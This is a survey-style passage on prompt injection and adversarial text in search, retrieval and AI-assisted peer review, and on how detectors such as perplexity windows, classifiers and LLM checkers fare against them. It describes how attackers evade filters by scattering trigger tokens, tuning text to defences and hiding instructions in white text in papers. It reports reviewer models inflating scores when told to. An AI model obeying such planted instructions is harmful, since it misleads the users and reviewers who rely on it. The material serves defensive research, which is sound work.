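A windowed filter splits the document into short windows, computes the perplexity of each, and flags the document if any exceeds a threshold. A 20-token window that contains only the gibberish has a perplexity of about 8,100 whether the document has 100 tokens or 4,000. If the insertion is split across two windows, with ten tokens in each, both still have a perplexity of about 520. Overlapping windows make a split less likely to affect detection. The filter needs no extra model calls, because the model has already computed a probability for every token.

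The cost is false alarms. If each window of a clean document has probability $\alpha$ of crossing the threshold and the document has $W$ windows, the chance of flagging it is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^W$$

if the windows are independent, as with the segment-based spam filter described earlier. The table shows the effect for 20-token windows that don't overlap.

| Document length in tokens | Windows | Clean documents flagged at 0.1% per window | Rate per window that keeps false alarms at 0.5% |
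|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 25 | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 9.5% | 0.005% |
| 3,920 | 196 | 17.8% | 0.0026% |

The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold for longer documents. In the idealised example, this would make gibberish almost no harder to detect. If window averages are normally distributed, lowering the false-positive rate per window from 0.1% to 0.0026% raises the threshold from about 5.6 nats to 6.2, still well below the average of 9 for a window full of gibberish.

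Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and can set off a filter. The shop's page might have a list of ingredients, a product code or a reference to a medical journal. A threshold high enough to allow these would also let through some gibberish. But unusual stretches tend to occur in the same documents, since a page with one product code often has twenty, so for a given false-alarm rate per window, fewer clean documents would trigger the filter than the formula gives.

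### Perplexity filters on real attacks

Li and colleagues tested a filter that scores each document by its perplexity, comparing their attacked documents with the original collections. The attack raised every document's perplexity. But only 2.7% to 11.4% of the attacked documents, depending on the collection, exceeded the 100th-highest perplexity in the original collection, and none exceeded the highest.

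A threshold at the 100th-highest value is strict, since it flags only about 0.2% of the clean documents. Li and colleagues conclude that perplexity detection doesn't work against their attack, but they didn't report results for a looser threshold or for perplexity measured over short windows of text. Ten inserted tokens at 9 nats each would raise the perplexity of a 120-token document from 33 to about 51, which wouldn't stand out in a varied collection. If all ten fell inside a 20-token window, they would raise that window's perplexity to at least 520. Their result is therefore good evidence that a single score per document misses the attack, but only weak evidence against perplexity detection in general.

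Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both versions. Their attacks inserted instructions into an email so that Gemini, acting as the user's assistant, would send private information to the attacker. One attack, Beam Search, adds a string of random-looking tokens. With one score per email, the filter caught 75% of these attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms, and 68% on Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 1% false alarm rate. When the attacker had used a different model, Gemma 2, to write the text, the filter caught 90% with a 0.56% false alarm rate.

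Windows of 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%, and 90.5% with a rate of at most 0.5%. The paper doesn't identify the model attacked in this test, so the gain from using windows is uncertain.

The emails were probably short. Shi and colleagues estimate that another defence roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted text, adding 100 to 200 tokens to a typical prompt. A typical email would then have 100 to 200 tokens, or five to ten windows. If a window is as likely to cause a false alarm on a web page as in an email, a threshold that flags 0.5% of clean emails of this length would flag 9% to 18% of clean pages as long as the shop's. The stricter threshold, which flags 0.1% of clean emails, would flag 2% to 4% of these pages.

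These false alarm rates matter because attacked pages are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an attack and the filter catches 90.5% of attacks. If the filter also flags 0.5% of clean pages, about one flagged page in seven contains an attack. If it flags 9% to 18% of clean pages, only one flagged page in 100 to 200 does, and a search engine that removed every flagged page would lose far more clean pages than attacked ones.

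The filter also failed against the attacks that mattered most. In a test on Gemini 2.0 with the false alarm rate set at 1%, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the attackers hadn't designed their text to get past the filter. Two of the three attack methods produce natural language, and Shi and colleagues expected the filter to be useful only against Beam Search.

Newer models may reduce the value of the filter further. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these attacks, and Beam Search's success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% in one scenario and from 98.6% to zero in another. TAP, which generates natural-language text, still succeeded in 53.6% and 94.6% of cases. The training worked best against the kind of text that a perplexity filter already catches.

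### When the adversarial text reads well

Two studies from 2026 got opposite results on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) wrote malicious documents that begin with a short trigger, ten tokens by default, chosen to make a dense retriever return the document. An injected instruction follows the trigger. Under GPT-2, a 2019 language model, 100 of these documents had an average perplexity of 154.1, compared with 46.6 for 100 clean documents.

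Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, had a language model write the whole adversarial document in fluent prose. They wanted to make a question-answering system give polite, well-written answers that contain no useful information. They measured perplexity with Llama-2-7B and reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. A filter that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

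| Collection | AUC | What it means for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.548 | Close to guessing |
| HotpotQA | 0.760 | Some separation, but many false alarms at practical thresholds |
| FiQA | 0.197 | Adversarial documents usually have lower perplexity than clean ones |

On FiQA, a filter would do better to flag documents with low perplexity, which would give an AUC of 0.803, but the same rule would give only 0.240 on HotpotQA. The two studies probably differ on FiQA because of how the adversarial text was produced. Tokens chosen to move a vector are hard to predict, while text from one language model is easy for another to predict, often easier than human writing.

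Even the large difference in perplexity that Chang and colleagues found would nearly disappear if the malicious text were a short passage inserted into a long document. If 100 tokens with a perplexity of 154.1 were added to a 3,900-token page with a perplexity of 46.6, the perplexity of the whole page would rise only to about 48.

Chang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter. A simple change to the malicious text brought its average perplexity below that of the clean documents, without making it less likely to be retrieved. Because the changed text was unusually predictable, a filter with both a lower and an upper perplexity limit might catch it, but they didn't test this. An attacker who knew both limits could aim for a perplexity between them.

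Measuring perplexity in windows can miss an insertion, because the attacker doesn't have to keep the inserted tokens together. When Chang and colleagues scattered the trigger's tokens at random through the malicious text, five of the retrievers they tested still returned the document in the top five for more than 80% of searches. OpenAI's retriever returned it for only 6%. A single token at 9 nats in a window of ordinary text raises that window's perplexity from 33 to 44, which is well within normal variation. A longer document would let the attacker spread the tokens further apart. It is unclear whether the trigger would still work when spread over 3,000 words, since the tested documents were short and dilution would probably weaken it.

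### Classifiers trained on known attacks

A classifier can learn from examples of attacked text instead of relying on one statistic. Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*. They attacked MS MARCO passages with PRADA, which substitutes synonyms, PAT, which adds a short trigger, and IDEM, which adds a connecting sentence. They kept only the altered passages that rose in rank, about 144,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and paired each with its original.

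They compared four kinds of detector:

- a spam score based on how often words occur in the passage and in the collection
- perplexity according to GPT-2
- a model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical
- BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the attacked passages

The table shows results for the first two when Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds using PRADA's training examples. "Clean flagged" is the share of original passages that the detector wrongly flagged.

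| Attack | Perplexity: attacks caught | Perplexity: clean flagged | Spam score: attacks caught | Spam score: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 69.8% | 17.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| PAT | 31.5% | 16.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| IDEM | 17.2% | 16.4% | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The perplexity filter flagged IDEM's passages hardly more often than clean ones because IDEM inserts ordinary sentences with normal perplexity. Length can't explain the failure, since the inserted sentence makes up about 17% of an average MS MARCO passage. On PRADA, the grammar model did slightly better than perplexity, catching 83.2% of the altered passages, but it also flagged 21.0% of the originals.

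The false alarm rate is high partly because the test uses equal numbers of attacked and clean passages and scores detectors on overall accuracy. Among the top 1,000 candidates for a real search, a filter with this threshold would discard around 170 clean passages. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the detector removes suspicious passages from a list of candidates before a reranker sorts the rest. They chose new thresholds for this test and measured how highly the remaining relevant passages ranked.

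The trained classifiers did very well on attacks they had seen in training but poorly on others. The three attacks leave different traces. A classifier trained on PRADA can learn to detect awkward synonyms, which doesn't help it find a smooth sentence from IDEM. A search engine would need examples of each new attack, and the shop owner could use a method missing from the training data.

Showing the classifier the search query as well as the passage made it more accurate in the first test but did harm in the second. All three attacks make a passage look more relevant to a query, so relevance becomes a clue that a passage is adversarial. The classifier then discards genuine passages that are relevant to the query. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving the query out.

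To run a BERT classifier on a long page, the search company has to choose a piece length, as it does with a perplexity filter. BERT's input limit means the shop's page would have to be split into eight pieces, and the owner's 20-token sentence would make up about 4% of one of them. If the company cut the page into 50 pieces of 60 words, close to the length of the training passages, the sentence would make up about a quarter of its piece. But with a 1% false-alarm rate per piece, the classifier would flag 8% of clean pages when using eight pieces and 39% when using 50.

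### Asking a language model to look for the attack

A language model can also act as the detector. Shi and colleagues asked a separate model whether a prompt contained an injected instruction, and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no". For most of these tests they used ShieldGemma, a model built to recognise harmful content. It caught 47% to 98% of attacks, depending on the attack method and the target model. They also report a large false-alarm rate without giving a figure. Their harmless examples were spam emails, which they think resemble the harmful content ShieldGemma learned to flag.

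Results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Shi and colleagues asked the target model itself to check for an attack, it caught between 22.8% and 81.6% of attacks, depending on which of three descriptions of injected instructions they put in the prompt. It did much better when they showed it the whole conversation instead of only the retrieved email, probably because the conversation shows what the user asked for. More harmless text inside the document would not help in this way.

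A detector that processes the document can also be attacked, since an attacker could insert a second instruction telling the detector to approve the page. Shi and colleagues avoid this with a classifier that receives only the user's request and the action the assistant is about to take, and checks whether the action fits the request. For example, sending an email doesn't fit a request for a summary. This was the strongest detector they tested, and the document's length doesn't affect it because it never receives the retrieved text. The method has no obvious equivalent for a ranker, because an attacked ranker still outputs an ordered list of documents, which is what the user asked for.

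*Adversarial Decoding* (2024) considers a filter that uses a language model to judge whether a text is readable. This filter can catch text that a perplexity check misses, because a string of words can be predictable and still make no sense. The paper's attack also optimises for the readability judgment, and so produces adversarial documents that people can read. On a long page, the filter would also have to judge each paragraph separately, because a 3,000-word page with one garbled sentence is still readable as a whole.

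Tests in which the attacker didn't plan for the filter therefore probably overstate how well it works. Shi and colleagues measured this by testing three attack methods against eight defences, first with text written for an undefended model and then with text written to get past the defence. The text written to get past the defence did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, an attacker could still use the text written for the undefended model, so those results don't show that the defences are safe.

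### Defences that lower accuracy

Tamber and Lin tried three defences against the attacks described earlier, in which they pasted a query or hid an unrelated sentence in a passage. They trained a classifier to recognise altered passages, retrained a retriever to score such passages lower, and told the relevance judges to be more cautious. The defences often made the systems less accurate on ordinary searches and sometimes penalised legitimate passages.

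A retriever trained to penalize pasted queries may also mark down legitimate pages that have a question as a heading. A judge that lowers the grade of any passage with an off-topic sentence has a similar problem, which would be worse on long pages. The shop's page probably has opening hours, a cookie notice and links to other products, which are unrelated to sleep but are not attacks. An off-topic sentence is weaker evidence of an attack in a 3,000-word page than in a short passage, because almost any page that long has one.

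A retrained retriever and a cautious prompt have one advantage over a filter, which is that they change a page's score instead of removing the page. A small mistake may move a legitimate page down a few places in the ranking but won't remove it.

### Locating the insertion

Much of the damage from false alarms comes from penalizing a whole document when only one part is flagged. If a detector could identify the suspicious part, the search engine could ignore it and rank the page on the rest. With 50 pieces and a 1% false-alarm rate per piece, a clean page would lose half a piece on average, or 1% of its text. That percentage would be the same for a page of any length. Removing every flagged page would instead remove 39% of clean pages with 50 pieces.

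A windowed filter already gives an approximate location, because the highest-scoring window is the likeliest place for the insertion. But it needs a window of about the right size. A more flexible method subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from each token's surprisal $s_t$ and looks for the continuous stretch with the highest total:

$$\max_{i \le j} \sum_{t=i}^{j} (s_t - c)$$

In the example, $c$ is 6.25 nats if set halfway between ordinary text and gibberish. Each ordinary token then lowers the total by 2.75 on average and each inserted token raises it by 2.75, so the 20 inserted tokens add 55. The stretch with the highest total begins and ends close to where the insertion does. In clean text, the highest total is due to chance and grows only with the logarithm of the document's length. Under the earlier assumption about how surprisal varies, it would be roughly 8 in a 100-token document and 14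 in one as long as the shop's page. Document length therefore hardly affects this method's ability to detect a solid block of gibberish. The method would still falsely flag lists of product codes and miss fluent inserted sentences.

Li and colleagues cite earlier work on perplexity detectors that examine individual tokens, and they consider such detectors insufficient against their attack. But their test used only one perplexity value per document, so it doesn't show how well a token-level detector would find their ten tokens.

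An experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that locating the insertion would help a defender. They replaced tokens in the malicious documents with blanks before retrieval. The attack still succeeded on every search when they blanked out ten random tokens, but it succeeded noticeably less often when they blanked out the trigger's own tokens. On a longer document, random blanks would be even less likely to hit the trigger. But to target the trigger, a defender must know which tokens to remove, and Chang and colleagues think this would be very hard in practice. Many of the trigger's tokens were common words, such as "business", and the attacker can move them around.

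The defender can sometimes find the insertion more easily by comparing the page with an earlier version. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its articles, and a search engine that revisits a page could keep the last copy. The comparison shows exactly which words are new, and the filter can score those alone, so the rest of the page doesn't dilute the signal and a long page causes no extra false alarms. The 20 tokens of gibberish would score 8,100 on a page of any length. This would work particularly well against the attack by Li and colleagues, which adds tokens to existing pages. It wouldn't help with a page that is new to the search engine, and the filter would need some tolerance for honest edits that add names or formulas.

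The shop owner could pass all of these tests by writing a clear and accurate sentence about magnesium and sleep. The sentence would have normal perplexity and good grammar, it would fit the page, and the page's history would show only that the owner had updated it. Website owners make such changes all the time, and many of them improve the page. A detector can't distinguish the owner's sentence from an honest edit from the text alone, because the only difference is the reason for writing it. An injected instruction is easier to detect because, however fluent it is, it addresses a language model instead of a reader, and there is no reason for a page about sleep to do that.

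### Measuring detection by length

The results above give one figure for each attack or collection, so they don't show how detection changes as documents get longer. The emails in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* are well designed for testing this. An experimenter could run a whole-text filter and a windowed filter on the same emails, first with a threshold chosen on the shortest emails and then with a separate threshold for each length. The first setting would show how a filter tuned on short texts performs on long ones. The second would show how many attacks each filter misses when false alarms stay constant across lengths.

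Measuring the false alarm rate would take more data than that set provides. With 500 clean documents at each length, one false alarm is a rate of 0.2%, and even if the filter flagged none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. Showing with the same confidence that a filter flags fewer than 0.1% of clean documents would take about 3,000 clean documents at each length, with no false alarms among them.

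## Tests on full-length real documents

Many of the success rates reported so far apply only when the model has already been given the attacked document. Yin and colleagues, for example, put their injected instructions into documents that were already on the ranker's candidate list. In a real search system, the attack works only if the system first retrieves the document from a large collection and the inserted text then changes what the model does with it.

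### Being found, then having an effect

Chang and colleagues tested both steps. They took 100 ordinary searches from each of 11 standard retrieval collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each search, they added one malicious document containing an instruction to give a fixed answer. The retriever never returned the malicious document in the top five. The instruction was unrelated to the subject of the search, so it had little similarity to the query.

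Their solution was the short trigger described earlier, which goes in front of the instruction and gets the document retrieved. The attacker needs only the retriever's vectors to write the trigger, and companies such as OpenAI sell these through a public service. The search starts with random strings of tokens, measures how similar each one makes the document to the query, and keeps the fifth that score highest. The next round favours tokens common in those strings. Thirty rounds took up to 150,000 model calls, but cost $0.21 with OpenAI's retriever.

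The table shows how often the document reached the top five on the study's default retriever.

| Trigger length | Average of 11 collections | NFCorpus (medical) | MS MARCO (web) | ArguAna (arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 tokens | 28.4% | 94.0% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 tokens | 63.0% | 100% | 35.3% | 16.6% |
| 10 tokens | 94.1% | 100% | 74.0% | 77.5% |

The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, which depended on how well the genuine documents matched the query. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. The shop owner's query about magnesium and sleep is popular, so genuine documents would probably match it closely.

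These tests used short documents. Chang and colleagues found no notable link between document length and vulnerability across collections averaging 46 to 232 words, but those averages describe the competing documents. The malicious document had about 60 words plus the trigger and was not embedded in a longer document. Ten trigger tokens made up roughly 11% of that text, compared with 0.3% of the shop's page, so the effect of a long host document remains untested.

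A host page could also make retrieval easier. The shop's page is about sleep, so a retriever might return it and the instruction hidden in it without any trigger. If the engine stores passages separately, however, it must return the passage containing the instruction for the attack to work. The finding that plain instructions are never retrieved therefore applies to standalone malicious documents and may not apply to an edited page.

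Chang and colleagues didn't test rerankers or systems that combine vectors with keyword matching, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

Once retrieved, the document made most of the 11 language models tested give the fixed answer to nearly every question. The attack worked less often on an assistant that searched real company emails and was built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The assistant retrieved the malicious email every time but gave the attacker's answer in only 2% of trials. Adding the user's question to the trigger raised that rate to 16%.

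When the malicious email asked for code to be run, the same model ran it in 4% of trials as a single agent and in 72% as a team of cooperating agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code saw only a teammate's request, not the email behind it. Even a 100% retrieval rate is therefore a poor guide to the final effect.

### Instructions found in preprints

A language model asked to review a scientific paper receives the paper directly, so the attacker doesn't need to get it retrieved first. Papers are also much longer than the passages used in most experiments, which makes them a good test of whether an injected instruction still works in a long document.

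Some researchers have already put text addressed to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such preprints. Ten contain a request for a positive review, three contain a request for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two contain both. The other three contain an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), this text was often white or microscopic.

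The count covers observed attempts and doesn't show that any of them worked. A human may have reviewed the paper, or a language model may have ignored the text. The count is probably too low, since *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit as a set of targeted searches, which would miss unexpected wording.

### The same texts in whole papers

Zhou and colleagues took one text of each kind from those preprints and inserted it into 100 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They put the text at the bottom of the last page in tiny white type. Five language models then rated each paper three times on a scale of 1 to 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

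| Reviewer model | No attack | Short request for a positive review | Strongest of the four texts | After up to three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 9.61 | 9.95 |

For the last column, a language model rewrote the text after reading the review it had produced. The figures use the best rating from any round, so part of the gain could be luck.

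Most of the papers had 11 to 26 pages. At 500 words a page, that is 5,500 to 13,000 words, roughly two to four times the length of the shop's page. The text that worked best on every model except GPT-5 has 38 words, which would be 0.3% to 0.7% of such a paper. The owner's 15-word sentence is 0.5% of the shop's page, so an insertion that makes up this little of a document can have a large effect if it is an instruction.

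Longer text didn't reliably work better. The outline has about 140 words, nearly four times as many as the 38-word text, but raised the rating less on four of the five models. The exception was GPT-5, which seems to resist open attempts to override its instructions. A request to recommend acceptance raised GPT-5's rating by 0.82, but the 38-word text, which combines a similar request with an override, raised it by only 0.20. The outline, which resembles ordinary reviewing guidelines, raised it by 1.24.

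Zhou and colleagues also grouped the papers by length and report that the attack worked in every group. This is the most direct evidence on length from whole papers, but the test couldn't have revealed much dilution. The 38-word text they used raised DeepSeek's scores almost to the maximum and hardly moved GPT-5's, so of the three models tested, only Gemini had room for a clear difference. The range of lengths was also narrow. Even an 11-page paper is long, so the test doesn't cover the larger fall in the inserted text's share of the document from a passage to a paper.

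### Position and repetition

Moving the 38-word text barely changed Gemini's average rating, which was 8.97 with the text at the top of the first page, 8.90 at the bottom of a middle page and 8.94 at the end.

A much larger study found only a slight effect. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from two conferences. They hid a general request for a positive review by altering the font so that human readers saw different text. The average rating rose from 6.86 to 7.21. The share of papers rated 8 was 62.7% with the request on the first page, 59.2% with it in the middle and 61.1% with it on the last page.

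Zhu and colleagues call this a U-shaped pattern. If the ratings were independent, chance might produce a gap as large as the one between the first page and the middle about once in 20 tries. The gap between the first and last pages is smaller. Neither study supports the strong preference for the end that Yin and colleagues saw in some models on passages, though the tasks differ, since a reviewer grades one paper and a setwise ranker compares four documents.

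Zhu and colleagues also repeated the request three, five, seven or nine times. The average rating was 7.29 with three copies and 7.25 with nine, although the inserted text's share of the document had tripled. If the instruction's influence depended on that share, the rating should have risen. They suggest that the model either follows such an instruction or doesn't, and that more copies add little. In Tamber and Lin's experiment, by contrast, repeating a search query in a passage made their attack much more successful.

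Inserting a request for a specific result worked better than inserting a request for general praise. GPT-5-mini never gave a paper 10 out of 10 without an attack or in response to the general request. When the inserted text included a request for that score, GPT-5-mini gave it in 30% of cases and the older GPT-4o-mini in nearly 57%.

### From ratings to recommendations

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) measured how often ten models gave a paper at least a "borderline accept", which matters more to an author than the average rating. Keuper placed a short text before each of 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024. The text either praised the paper and asked for high scores or criticized it and asked for low ones.

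| Model | No attack | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Gemini and Mistral already accepted nearly everything, so the favourable text had little room to change their decisions. The unfavourable text is a better test, and it reversed almost every decision. Li and colleagues' unrelated tokens only slightly reduced a document's chance of being retrieved, but the shop owner's rival might do far more damage with an instruction if they can edit the page and a language model judges it.

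Both studies tested GPT-5-mini, but its ratings rose only slightly in Zhu and colleagues' study, while its recommendations changed completely in Keuper's. Document length probably doesn't explain the difference, because both studies used full conference papers. Keuper's text asked for high scores, while Zhu and colleagues' general request didn't mention them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a one-point rise in a rating can turn a borderline rejection into an acceptance. Zhu and colleagues also gave the model reference papers for each score and told it to be critical.

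The Llama and DeepSeek models in Keuper's table barely reacted, and more than half of their ratings weren't on the permitted scale. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions poorly are therefore harder to manipulate. Alternatively, the software running these models may have truncated long prompts and kept only the end, which would have discarded any text placed before the paper.

Local models did react strongly in *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 kinds of inserted text on 13 models, always placing the text on the last page. The most effective one raised Mistral-Small's acceptance rate by 86 percentage points, and the rate for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose by 48 points. The inserted texts differed from Keuper's, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether truncation caused the different results.

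None of the 15 texts raised GPT-5's acceptance rate. This is compatible with the higher ratings that Zhou and colleagues found, because a rating can rise without crossing the threshold for acceptance, and the two studies also differed in wording and scale. In LongPIBench, however, the instructions that claimed authority worked more than half the time on the newer GPT-5.6, so GPT-5's resistance to these texts doesn't show that OpenAI's later models are safe on long documents.

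Sahoo and colleagues used 170 real papers and 30 conference templates, which have the layout of a paper but no scientific content. Comparing the two groups could show whether scientific content protects against an inserted instruction, but the main results combine them. Templates were only 15% of the documents used for the open models, so they can't explain most of the 86-point rise.

### Finding the instruction in a long paper

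Although the injected text made up only a small share of each paper, DeepSeek detected 99 of 100 attacks when Zhou and colleagues told it to check for such text before scoring. With this check, the average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 average for clean papers.

The average does not show the errors on individual papers, which went in both directions. Scores were more than 1.5 points above the no-attack rating for 25 papers and more than 1.5 points below it for 17. Using a separate detector and removing the attack text before the reviewer saw the paper worked better. The detector caught 97 attacks, and only three papers still had ratings that were too high, while none had ratings that were too low.

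Attacks written to avoid detection did much better. The version that checked and scored in one step caught only 24 of 100 such attacks, and the average rating was 8.11. This matches the earlier results on short emails, where filters also looked stronger against attackers who hadn't prepared for them.

### Hidden text, visible text and text that never arrives

An attack in white text works only if the system extracts that text from the file. Keuper tested visible, white and tiny text on several tools. ChatGPT and the tools that read the PDF's stored text picked up all three. Google's Gemini web service and a tool that read the page as an image missed the white and tiny versions. Zhou and colleagues limit their findings to systems that extract text, because white text doesn't show up in an image of the page.

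Keuper compared how visible and hidden text are extracted, but not how they affect scores. If a system passes only plain text to the model, colour and size are lost, so the same words in the same place should have the same effect whether or not they are hidden from human readers.

Authors can also raise scores with visible changes. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes one attack that repeatedly rewrote a paper's presentation without changing its evidence. It succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, about as much as the best fixed instruction did on GPT-5. Another study reported a gain of 0.45 points. Such rewriting can change far more of the paper than a hidden sentence does, so these results provide no evidence about small insertions.

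Truncation is a problem again with long papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI review systems by hiding text in the conclusions of rejected ICLR papers. One system, LLM-Review, usually cuts off the conclusion because its input limit is too low, so the researchers added the text directly to its input. This allows a fair comparison of how the models respond, but a real author who hid the text in the conclusion would often have failed with LLM-Review.

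The researchers in the same study warn against reading too much into a high score for a "rejected" paper. They took the papers from a preprint server, and they suggest that authors often post versions improved in response to reviewers. Even without an attack, the average score was above the borderline for acceptance.

### Résumés, web pages and news articles

Résumé screening ranks candidates against one another. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested self-promotional text that added no new qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's rank when the résumés were of similar quality and few applicants used it. The advantage shrank quickly as more applicants used it, and collapsed when its use was widespread.

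This confirms that inserted text can change a ranking of real-world documents, but not that it works in long ones, since a résumé is usually only a page or two. LongPIBench is better evidence on length because its inputs, which included CVs, were thousands of tokens long, but it didn't rank them.

The result also shows a limit of attacks that change one document at a time. If every shop selling magnesium added similar text to its page, the owner might gain nothing, even if the text worked perfectly when no other shop used it. A success rate measured against unaltered competing pages would then be too high, whatever the length of the page.

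The closest test on complete web pages is still the small one by Qian and colleagues. Its modest gains could be due to dilution, truncation or the choice of models. It tested only injected instructions, so its results may not apply to an ordinary sentence about magnesium inserted into a 3,000-word page and scored by a current ranker.

Przybyła and colleagues confirmed that substituting words in news articles of several hundred words can fool at least the classifiers they tested. But their attacks could change words throughout the article, so they did not test the effect of inserting a single sentence. None of these results comes from legal filings, which can be much longer than news articles and differ from scientific papers in structure and purpose.
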